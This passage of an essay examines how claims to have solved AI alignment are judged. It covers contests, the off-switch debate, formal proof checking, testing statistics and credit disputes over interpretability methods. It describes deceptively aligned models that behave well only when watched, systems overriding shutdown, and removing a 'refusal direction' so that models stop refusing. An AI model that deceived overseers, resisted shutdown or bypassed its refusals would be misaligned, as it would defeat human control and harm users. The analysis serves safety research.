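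The most impatient group has a disproportionate influence on what the public hears. If 19 of 20 groups working on alignment would wait for their reviewers before announcing a solution, the remaining group still determines when the public first hears a claim that alignment has been solved.

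## How claimed solutions have been judged

On 20 May 2026, a small American start-up, Artificial Epistemics (2026), claimed in a press release that it had "effectively solved" the problems of AI safety and alignment.

### A solution by press release

The founders, Joseph Firestone and Mark McElroy, distinguish rules from rule-making rules. A rule might forbid a chatbot to recommend a dose of medicine. A rule-making rule would give it a way to decide whether a claim is true or a value legitimate, so that it could work out its own rules for situations nobody had anticipated. The founders think most alignment work, including the written constitution Anthropic uses for its model Claude, provides only rules. They designed their product, the Susty Code, to supply rule-making rules. They argue that alignment depends on the accuracy and morality of what an AI system says and does, and that a system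 able to test both is therefore as well aligned as fallible knowledge allows.

The press release links to a white paper as evidence. The release doesn't mention any model the company has tried the code on, any harmful behaviour the code removed, or anyone outside the company who has examined it. The argument also has a gap, because a system can know what people count as true and moral without acting on it. A deceptively aligned model could apply the Susty Code correctly when someone was checking and pursue another goal the rest of the time.

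The qualification about fallible knowledge makes the claim hard to refute, because Artificial Epistemics could blame any failure on that fallibility. The company also wants leading AI developers to build its tools into their products, which gave it a commercial reason to announce a solution.

This claim is easy to dismiss because so little came with it. Others are harder to dismiss at a glance because they come with long technical papers. Such papers are now much weaker evidence that somebody has worked hard on the problem, since anyone can ask a chatbot for twenty pages of definitions, equations and references. This also hurts an unknown researcher with a real breakthrough, because at first her paper looks like all the others.

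### Whether alignment is nearly solved

Some people with long experience in the field also think most of the problem has been solved. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He assumed no further progress on alignment in the new estimate.

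One reason for their optimism is that developers now train AI differently. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI systems could ever learn human values. The dominant training method then was trial and error in a simulation. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to get human values into such a process. Language models learn mainly from human writing, and Garriga-Alonso thinks this gives them a fairly good understanding of human values.

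He also thinks that developers can recover from mistakes. New models are expensive to train and improve on old ones fairly smoothly, so he doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Developers can therefore find out what is wrong with one model and do better with the next. Researchers have made this easier by building "model organisms", artificial cases of misalignment in which they can measure whether a remedy works. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says that basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected.

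Greenblatt still doesn't think alignment is nearly solved, and neither do Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who lead alignment teams at Anthropic. All three worry about systems much more capable than their human supervisors, which nobody has had to oversee yet. Leike calls the present work alignment "on easy mode". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He estimates that they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reduce the risk to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

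The two sides mostly agree about how today's models behave, but disagree about how much that behaviour reveals about much more capable models. Garriga-Alonso's argument works for failures that people notice and survive. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, users complain and the developer retrains it. But nobody learns from a failure that the system hides. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI systems to have far more ways of hiding their actions once they are more powerful than people.

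Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment requires superintelligent agents that behave well, so good behaviour in present models couldn't show that anyone has solved it. Even Dalrymple's lower figure for the chance of human extinction is one in 20, and few people would consider the problem solved at that level of risk.

### What the contests rewarded

Anyone who runs a contest for alignment proposals has to decide what deserves a prize. Paul Christiano funded an early one, the AI Alignment Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran for four rounds. As Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *From Announcement*, the first round drew far more good work than they had dared to hope for, so they tripled the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the figures for each round:

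| Round | Entries | Winners | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| January to March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The rounds add up to $60,000, although the same page gives the total as $50,000.

Researchers could win the prize without having solved a problem. In the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave first prize to Vanessa Kosoy for a research agenda. They liked it because it was more accessible than earlier writing on the subject, contained promising ideas, and explained her choice of problems concretely enough for other people to disagree with her. Mowshowitz and Slepnev write in *Announcement* that the fourth-round winners included Alexander Turner, for a way of penalising an AI system's impact on the world, and Wei Dai, partly for describing two neglected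 problems.

The organisers ended the prize because fewer people entered each round. A commenter on *Announcement* suggested that about 30 newcomers had tried once and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could write. The commenter had felt the same way in the second round.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, chose a narrower problem for its contest in early 2022. The problem was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. A model rewarded for answers that its trainers believe are true may learn to tell the truth, or it may learn to predict what they will believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training may not favor either habit, because both earn the same reward if the trainers ask only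 questions they can answer correctly. The two habits lead to different answers later, when the trainers are wrong.

ARC treated the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the model, and the breaker describes a situation, however unlikely, in which that training would still produce a model that tells people what they expect to hear. For example, a builder might reward simpler models, hoping that honesty is simpler than predicting people's beliefs. The breaker can reply that some future model might think in concepts very unlike ours, and that translating those concepts into human language could then be more complicated than predicting what people believe.

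Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry won if it survived every counterexample that ARC had described so far. This standard is unusually clear, but a winning proposal could still fail as soon as somebody thought of a new counterexample.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a proposal in its ELK contest. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and gave eight of them a total of $70,000. The Alignment Forum copy adds that ARC would have paid another $15,000 for proposals from Holden Karnofsky if he had not sat on its board. Karnofsky had spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem and didn't think he had made substantive progress on alignment.

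The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the maximum prize of $50,000. ARC later published a paper on an open problem that it considered central to its work on ELK, so it evidently didn't think any entrant had solved ELK.

A proposal didn't qualify if ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered it. One entrant who was told this about two rough ideas posted them in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* and asked for an explanation. ARC also promised to release summaries of the proposals along with the counterexamples to them. A counterexample is more useful to a rejected author than a low score, because the author can argue that the proposal would work in the situation described.

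Our researcher's shutdown method would probably not have done well under such rules. She has experimental results, but the breaker only has to describe a conceivable situation in which the method fails. The rules suit a problem about systems that don't exist yet, though they test an idea's logic and provide little evidence of how well it works on a real model.

### The off-switch dispute

People have also discussed a much larger contest, in which the organisers would pay a thousand leading AI researchers $1 million each to work on alignment for three months and offer another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers couldn't refute. The main aim was to persuade the thousand researchers that the problem is hard. One objection was that they might all believe they had solved it without understanding what was supposed to be difficult. Another was that alignment researchers and the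 people who propose solutions don't always agree about whether an idea has failed.

The example was a proposal, from a paper Stuart Russell co-wrote, for getting AI systems to accept being switched off. The designers make the system try to do what people want but leave it unsure what that is. The system then has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence about what they want.

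Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system is deciding whether to sell a company's old warehouse. It assigns a 60% chance to the sale being worth +10 to the owners and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. If it sells without asking, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it asks first and the owners stop every bad sale, it gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, an average of 6. Asking has the highest average, so the system asks and leaves the off-switch alone.

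More generally, if the action is worth u to the owners, asking is worth the average of max(u, 0). That is never less than either the average of u or 0, so a system with perfectly reliable owners never loses by asking.

The results change once the system has learned a lot about its owners. The table shows what happens if it becomes 99% sure that the sale is good, and if the owners also make the wrong decision 5% of the time.

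| The system's situation | Sell without asking | Switch off | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure, owners never err | 2.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 99% sure, owners never err | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% sure, owners err 5% of the time | 9.8 | 0 | 9.4 |

In the last row, the system does better by ignoring its owners. This does little harm if it is right about their wishes. But it could be 99% sure and still be wrong, perhaps because its designers gave it a poor theory of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. It would then override the off-switch just when its owners needed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others think this objection defeats the proposal. Russell disagrees, according to someone who had discussed it with him.

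A defender of the proposal could say that designers should make the system consider such a wide range of possible human values that it never becomes too confident. A critic would answer that nobody knows how to choose a range that is certain to include the right values. I think the critics have shown that the proposal is incomplete, but not that it is useless, since a system that defers while it is still learning is safer than one that never defers.

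Both sides accept the arithmetic and would predict the same result from a simple simulation. They disagree about whether a very capable system would be mistaken about human values without noticing, and no experiment on present systems can settle that. The lack of a decisive test also weakens the penalty for a premature claim, because a researcher loses her reputation only if people agree that she was wrong.

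### A proof that computers checked in a day

Mathematicians settled a far more famous claim, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, almost at once. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026 and had found it with Claude.

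He released about 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper, because the full argument would be far too long for people to check. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the logic has no gaps. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

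Within hours Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel had accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.)

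A proof can pass Lean's checks without proving what its author says it proves, for example if the difficult part is assumed in a definition. Logan (2025), in *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had announced another, much shorter Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He reported that it compiled fully and contained no "sorry", which marks a missing step in Lean. Neither would show that the theorem in his code was the Riemann Hypothesis.

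For Alpöge's proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file containing only the standard statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Two independent programs confirmed that this statement was exactly the one Alpöge had proved. Several checkers then tested the proof itself. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

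The Riemann hypothesis result is as secure as any new theorem could be, but people don't yet understand it. On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, accepted that Alpöge's proof had been "formally verified" (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). It expected rigorous human understanding to be arduous to reach and defended its slow process for evaluating solutions. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

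According to the same article, Alpöge made his announcement the week Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. If the company had announced an alignment breakthrough that week, its financial interest would have been a good reason to doubt the claim. Readers can ignore the company's motives when judging the Riemann proof, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the check.

Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, claimed the same result without using AI. He had shown colleagues a 900-page draft proof months earlier. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, mathematicians were still working through it after they had verified Alpöge's. Readers of an alignment paper also have to follow a long argument and look for mistakes, but they may not agree, as Masullo's readers do, about what would count as a mistake.

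### Why alignment has no such checker

The Riemann proof had to pass four tests, and the shutdown method would have trouble with most of them.

| Test | Riemann proof | Shutdown method |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right thing to establish? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement | Researchers disagree about how a system must behave to count as aligned |
| Does the code run? | Dozens of people compiled it | Other teams can run it if she releases it |
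| Does the result match the claim? | Two programs found that the statements were identical | She tested present models but makes a claim about much more capable ones |
| Is every step valid? | Several independent checkers accepted the proof | Experts have to judge the experiments and the forecast for themselves |

She could still use Lean for part of the work, such as proving that any system with a certain kind of goal will accept being switched off. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that her training method gives a real model that kind of goal. The same limitation applies to the off-switch proposal, where a Lean proof of the arithmetic would not settle the disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky.

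Experiments can't fill the gap completely. Suppose she improves her method until the model accepts shutdown in all of 1,000 trials. The true failure rate could still be 0.3%, because a model that fails that often has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. In general, n trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To support a claim of one failure in a billion, someone would need about three billion trials without a failure. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie warns against applying the aviation figure directly to AI. Engineers know a good deal about how aircraft fail and how often, but nobody has a list of all the ways an AI system might fail or a record of how often they happen.

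The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the model will later face. Unlike an aircraft part, a model might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, so it could pass all three billion trials and resist shutdown afterwards.

Some people nevertheless take the Riemann proof as a good sign for alignment. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) argues that an AI system that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network. Claude was capable of superhuman mathematics and, in his view, trustworthy enough to work unsupervised for weeks. He concludes that AI systems may be able to do alignment research before they become too dangerous to trust with it.

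The evidence that Claude was trustworthy is weak, since it is mostly that nothing bad made the news. The comparison also leaves out the checker, which let mathematicians test Claude's finished proof without trusting Claude or knowing how it had worked. If Claude produced an alignment method of the same length, people would have to trust either Claude or their own reading of the method.

A commenter on Snider's essay doubts that there is a solution to find. The commenter thinks the only possible alignment is a weak kind that lasts until a superintelligent system has a strong reason to break it. If so, a superhuman alignment researcher would report that the solution people want doesn't exist, and people would tell it to try harder. The commenter admits that this is an intuition, not an argument. Still, there is a real danger that a system under pressure to produce a solution could offer a false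 one that people can't tell from a real one.

### How often anyone checks

Alignment researchers have no automatic checker for their claims, so they depend on each other to test them. Outside teams have broken many safety methods soon after publication.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a small pilot study of how often alignment papers cite outside checks of their central claims. Navaie looked at ten papers: four on training with human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the proportion of papers citing such a check is 0 to 27.8%.

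The interval is wide because ten papers is a small sample. If one alignment paper in five cited an outside check, a random sample of ten would still include no such paper about 11% of the time. Navaie also scored the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have given the same scores. He presents the figures as indicative and is working on a study of at least 30 papers with two readers.

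His measure also misses most replications by other teams, because they usually happen after publication and the original paper can't cite them. The pilot therefore suggests that few authors arrange an outside check before publication, but it doesn't show how many claims other people test later. For a breakthrough, the check before publication may matter more, since a company could start using the method within weeks.

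The ten papers did much better on admitting uncertainty, with nine discussing their limitations in some detail. Only four, the three red-teaming papers and the one on robustness, reported a worst case or tested the method against an adversary. None of the papers on human feedback or interpretability did so. Our researcher's shutdown method is a training method, and this kind of testing seems to be less common in that part of the field.

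Navaie also audited eight alignment papers against ECAISA, his proposed evidence standards. Readers scored each paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle, and their scores had a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If chance alone would have produced agreement on half the scores, the readers agreed on about 90% of them.

In every area the audit covered, the papers scored near zero for keeping a structured record of uncertainties and for quantifying the remaining risk. So authors often write that their method has limits but rarely estimate how likely it is to fail. Eight papers are too few to describe the whole field, and the audit didn't test whether claims with high scores are more likely to be true.

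### The planned alignment journal

The new alignment journal could make outside checking more common. Its organisers think reviewers' time is the scarcest resource in the field, so they plan to pay reviewers. Each accepted paper would come with an abstract by its reviewers, explaining whom the paper is for, what it contributes and which caveats apply. If the paper claimed a breakthrough, readers would learn much more from this abstract than from the acceptance alone.

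The organisers hope eventually to publish papers within about a month of submission. A researcher afraid of being scooped might accept a delay of a month but not a year. The organisers expected to open for submissions in April 2026 at the earliest and had secured funding for the first year. They also warned that the project could fail, for example by wasting researchers' time or becoming a bottleneck for people seeking status.

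Bad submissions are a risk for a journal that pays its reviewers, especially now that chatbots can write papers. One reader suggested that authors pay a deposit, which would go to the reviewers if they rejected the paper as worthless. The deposit would be a small version of the penalty an unknown researcher might accept to make her claim more believable. One reply welcomed the idea but expected trouble with university administrators. Another reply pointed to *Quantum*, a ten-year-old physics journal that readily waives its modest fees. Bad papers don't seem to have overwhelmed it, because its editors reject them before review.

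The journal will focus at first on theory and concepts, including formal safety proofs and scalable oversight, and on related experiments. This would suit someone with a new argument about off-switches. It would help our researcher less, because she most needs another team to train a model with her method and try to make it resist shutdown, and the organisers don't yet plan to publish replications.

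## Who has received credit for safety results

In several cases, two teams have replicated each other's work by separately developing the same alignment method and publishing at about the same time. Most of these overlaps were friendly, but a few led to public arguments about citation. They give some idea of what our researcher could expect if she published her shutdown method.

### Sparse autoencoders

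A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, such as academic citations, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover the features. It learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a long list of candidate features, and its training penalises it for using many at once:

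loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is the model's activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version, c lists the strength of each feature, and α sets the size of the penalty. Many of the resulting features are easy to name, such as one that responds only to apostrophes.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. Their team of five came mostly from small research groups such as EleutherAI and Apollo Research. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed on 4 October, with 24 authors from Anthropic.

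A member of the smaller team wrote *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* to explain the differences. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on 8 billion tokens (pieces of text), while the smaller team used 10 million. But the smaller team studied bigger language models, with up to 410 million parameters compared with an estimated 13 million in Anthropic's, so neither paper made the other redundant.

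Both groups acknowledged a report that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted on the Alignment Forum in 2022. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that they were building on it. Bricken and colleagues called their approach similar to it, and noted that independent work on sparse autoencoders had led to the "recent manuscript" by Cunningham's team. The member of the smaller team wasn't sure how directly the forum report had inspired Anthropic. He welcomed the overlap as a form of replication and believed that it had pleasantly surprised both teams, which suggests that they hadn't coordinated their releases.

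| Date | Who | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Yun and colleagues | Applied a related technique, sparse dictionary learning, to a language model |
| September 2022 | Anthropic researchers | Studied superposition in toy models and listed dictionary learning among three possible remedies |
| Late 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | Reported early tests of sparse autoencoders on the forum |
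| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Found interpretable features in language models with up to 410 million parameters |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Studied one small model in much greater detail, with far more training data |

Any of these rows could arguably count as the first, depending on whether the credit should go to the general technique, the suggestion, the early test or the full demonstration. Nobody seems to have disputed the credit, perhaps because each group could claim a contribution of its own.

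The forum report was the most likely to be overlooked, because later readers could easily credit the idea to the longer papers. Sharkey also co-authored Cunningham's paper, so he shares the credit for it, but Braun and Millidge get credit only when people cite the report.

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without any retraining. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, record a model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one from the other. They add the difference to the model's activity while it responds to something else:

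steered activity = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the activity on the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ are the activity on the contrasting prompts, and c sets the strength. A model given the words "I hate you because" normally continued with an insult, but it produced a declaration of love when the "Love" vector was added.

The group first described this work in a forum post about the model GPT-2. According to *ActAdd*, they turned it into a full paper in August 2023, with a few more systematic tests.

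Readers of the original post disagreed about how new the method was. One critic wanted a proper comparison with a December 2022 paper on task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts differences between models' weights. Another reader thought the group had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use and shouldn't present them as entirely new. The group replied that their method, unlike task arithmetic, requires no extra training.

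The quarrel was partly a misunderstanding. Because of a confusing layout, the critic thought the related-work section cited two papers, when it cited 14, some in footnotes. The group rearranged the section and added a paragraph on task arithmetic. Their later paper is much more careful about credit. In it, they name a 2020 system as an early antecedent, credit Subramani and colleagues (2022) with finding steering vectors by a slower method, and say that Li and colleagues (2023) developed a similar technique independently.

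Zou, Phan and colleagues presented a broader set of methods for reading and controlling concepts such as honesty inside a model in *Representation Engineering* (October 2023). They described Turner's method as the culmination of a series of blog posts, crediting the informal work as well as the paper. Turner and colleagues later wrote that representation engineering "followed our work" and listed the differences in models and tasks. Neither group accused the other of copying in these papers.

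Some later papers cite a 2024 revision of Turner's paper alongside the 2023 version of *Representation Engineering*, so a reader who goes by the years would wrongly think that Zou's group came first.

### The argument over refusal

A sharper dispute began in April 2024, when interpretability researchers posted evidence that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. Removing that direction stopped models from refusing, but they still wrote coherently.

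Dan H, who co-wrote *Representation Engineering* and was the first to criticize the GPT-2 post, passed on a complaint from Andy Zou. Zou said a section of their paper had shown "exactly this" and pointed to a demonstration in its public code that made a model comply with a harmful request.

The group answered that the section was about making one model refuse more reliably, whereas they had found a consistent way to stop several models from refusing. They hadn't known about the demonstration, which covered one prompt on one model. Zou replied that getting past a refusal only required reversing the sign of the direction. He added that people generally consider it plagiarism or citation misconduct to knowingly leave out the most closely related experiments, though he accepted that the norms for a blog post were weaker.

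The exchange doesn't establish misconduct. The group said they had always planned to cite *Representation Engineering* in their academic paper and had overlooked the related work section in the post. An outsider who knew all the authors thought the group had originally assigned credit poorly, but considered the accusation of plagiarism wrong because testing an idea in new conditions and on larger models is original work.

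Within days the group had added a related work section and removed the post's citation instructions. In *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, Arditi called the request for a citation "highly reasonable" and accepted that his group was at fault for omitting it. He explained that their reply had dealt only with the charge of duplication because Dan H added the citation request afterward. Dan H wrote that Neel Nanda had agreed to cite the earlier paper, and that this would resolve the matter if the coverage was fair. The two sides settled the citation dispute but never agreed on whether the results were the same.

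Before the dispute began, another researcher had posted an early version of the method for steering models past refusals on the Alignment Forum. They mentioned this post in a comment during the discussion, but used most of the comment to defend the new work as original.

### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two teams released inoculation prompting, a technique for training on data that teaches a useful skill and a bad habit together. The trainer gives the examples an instruction that asks for the bad habit, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Since the instruction already explains the habit, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it in general.

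In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of the training examples, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. They also tested three datasets that each made models broadly misaligned, including one that contained insecure code. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment in all three.

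Two teams are unlikely to have picked such an unusual name independently, so they had probably been in touch before publishing. They don't seem to have argued publicly over priority afterward. Releasing two papers together is an easy way to avoid a race, since neither team has to cut its checks short or lose the citations that scooped teams usually lose. But it only works if the teams know about each other and trust each other not to publish early.

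Betley and colleagues had already found that training models on insecure code didn't make them broadly misaligned if the examples presented the code as educational. Tan and colleagues cite this result and argue that the educational setting works as a kind of inoculation. Betley's team gets credit for the observation, and the later teams for turning it into a general, named method.

### Whether a forum post counts

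In these cases, academic authors did cite forum posts. *Representation Engineering* cites four blog posts by Turner and his colleagues. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites a report that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted more than three years earlier, in 2022. But most of these authors work on closely related problems, and some read the same forums. A machine learning researcher who never visits the Alignment Forum might miss a post there.

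Even people who cite posts may not accept that a post establishes priority. The critic of the GPT-2 post said that results are usually dated from the first full-length paper on arXiv, because otherwise researchers would rush out snippets before doing careful work. By that standard, the paper on task arithmetic came first, although someone had pointed out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion were adding and subtracting model weights in October 2022, two months before the paper appeared.

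Dan H made a related argument in the refusal dispute. He was happy for people to post rough research notes without a thorough account of earlier work, as long as they didn't expect anyone to cite the notes. He feared that if researchers could claim credit without giving it, they would have reason to post notes every day just to establish priority. A forum moderator had earlier suggested treating a post as a journal submission and the comments as its peer review. On that view, missing citations are a normal fault in a draft, and the author should have a chance to fix them.

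Credit can become muddled even after formal publication. Cunningham's preprint listed Cunningham, Ewart and Logan Riggs as equal first authors. The conference version (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) has the same title but lists Robert Huben first. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* cites the paper under Cunningham's name, while *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites it under Huben's. Readers could easily take the two citations for different papers.

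### Publicity and earlier work

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* lists the smaller team's paper directly before Anthropic's, so Anthropic's size didn't keep the smaller team out of the academic record. The wider public may have been less aware of the smaller team's work. The abstract in Anthropic's announcement, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), mentions earlier efforts in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics only in general terms. That is normal for an abstract, but people who read no further wouldn't learn that another team had published a similar method a few weeks earlier.

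Non-profits promote their work too. The Center for AI Safety's *Representation Engineering* presented its method as a new way of understanding models. A forum post, *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, objected that the blogger had overstated the paper's contribution. Alexander had compared the method with searching for individual neurons, but the post argued that the natural comparison was with linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers had long trained on models' internal activity. The post found only one comparison with such a classifier in the paper, and there the classifier seemed to detect concepts just as well. The post still credited the paper with a clear framework and with combining detection and control in one method.

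Dan H has complained that "Mediocre big AI company papers get lots of hype", and that the alignment community pays far more attention to a topic when a group it knows takes it up. His example was backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, which he had been urging people to study since about 2019. He was comparing the attention with what his own work had received, and he offered no measurements, but the complaint is plausible.

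An unknown researcher can benefit from a company's publicity. The post comparing the two autoencoder papers was addressed to people who had already noticed Anthropic's paper. Doing the same would be harder for our researcher if a company published something like her shutdown method a month after she did, because she would have to persuade readers that the two methods were alike before she could claim to have been first.

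### Work that stayed private

People rarely get credit for work they kept private. Cunningham's smaller team published first, but Anthropic's researchers had been exploring remedies for superposition since 2022 and may well have had working autoencoders earlier. Outsiders can't check that without something like a hash commitment.

Researchers can overlook a published result if nobody draws attention to it. Zou's group included its demonstration of bypassing refusal in its public code but didn't report it in the paper, and Arditi's group missed it. According to Dan H, Zou's group had also tried removing a direction completely, as Arditi's group later did, and hadn't found a substantial benefit for bypassing refusals. If Zou's group had published that comparison, Arditi's group would have had to explain why its own results were better.

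Conjecture's silence about chain-of-thought prompting had a similar effect. Turner and colleagues, for instance, credit step-by-step prompting to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. Conjecture may not have minded, since it had chosen to keep quiet.

### Is there a settled custom?

These episodes show at most a loose custom. Researchers generally cite a forum post if they know about it and think it is close to their own work, and they usually add a citation when somebody complains. They haven't agreed whether a post can establish priority, how thoroughly its author must search for earlier work, or how similar two results must be before the second counts as a repeat.

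Most enforcement has happened in comment threads. This is quick, but it works best for people whom others already listen to. Dan H could get a response because readers knew his work, and even he felt that people ganged up on him whenever he raised academic standards. A newcomer with the same complaint might get no reply. Commenters who improve a paper also can't count on credit, whereas the planned alignment journal would credit its reviewers by name. But Dan H said he would be happy to make two readers co-authors after they found a simpler version of a formula in another of his group's papers.

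Known disputes are also a biased sample, because they involve only people who noticed an overlap and objected in public. Researchers who settled the matter by email left no public record, and neither did those who never discovered that someone had repeated their work. The friendly cases are biased too. We know about the autoencoder overlap partly because someone on the smaller team wrote about it cheerfully. Four or five episodes can show that a fair outcome is possible, but not how often it happens.

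None of them involved a claim to have solved alignment, either, and people may be much less relaxed about sharing the credit for that.

### Results produced by AI

Authors can now publish safety methods that an AI system devised. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, automated researchers proposed training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. These methods also worked on a test that the automated researchers hadn't trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

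For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests. Their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the automated researchers human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results.

The comparison doesn't fairly measure human ability against machine ability. Eight hours is very little time for alignment research, and the human researchers submitted "one-shot" methods, which suggests that they couldn't test and revise them as the automated researchers could. Repeated attempts alone can make a large difference. If a person makes one attempt, an automated researcher makes 20, and all 21 are equally likely to be the best, the automated researcher will have the best one about 95% of the time without being any more capable.

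Scientific journals generally don't accept an AI system as an author, because authors have to take responsibility for their work. Formal credit for an automated result therefore goes to people. Those who chose the failures, built the tests and checked the results probably have the strongest claim. Someone who only supplied a starting idea has a weaker claim if the automated researchers did just as well without one, as they did in this study.

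The paper attributes the methods to automated researchers. A less candid author could present such a method as their own, and readers would have trouble telling. Several teams running similar AI systems on the same public tests may also find the same method in the same week. Being first would then depend largely on who paid for computing time first, which is a poor reason to give anyone most of the credit.

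Our researcher's method could fall into this category, because anyone can measure how often a model resists shutdown. The study covered only failures that existing tests could measure. An alignment breakthrough would also have to address failures that nobody yet knows how to measure. Whoever worked out how to test for them would deserve a large share of the credit, even if an AI system then found the fix.

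## Whether a promise to publish can hold

Credit gives a researcher a reason to publish, but a company that wants her method to itself can offer her money, computing power or a senior job. She could promise, before she has found anything, to turn such offers down. Whether she would keep the promise depends on what she would have to give up once she has something to sell, and on whether she has the right to publish the method.

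### Cheap before the discovery, costly after it

Suppose our researcher has a 1% chance of ever making an alignment breakthrough, and a company would pay $20 million for exclusive rights to it (both figures are invented). When she promises to publish, the expected cost to her is $200,000, but if she makes the breakthrough, keeping the promise will cost her $20 million. She gets the benefits of promising, such as donors' trust, straight away.

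A researcher who intends to sell her method can promise to publish it just as easily as one who doesn't, so other people can learn little from the promise about what she will do. Even a researcher who makes the promise sincerely may break it, because she is offered more money than she had ever imagined or because the buyer persuades her that its safety team will make better use of the method than the public would.

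If she weighs the offer against everything she would lose by accepting it, she keeps her promise when

V < K + R + qD

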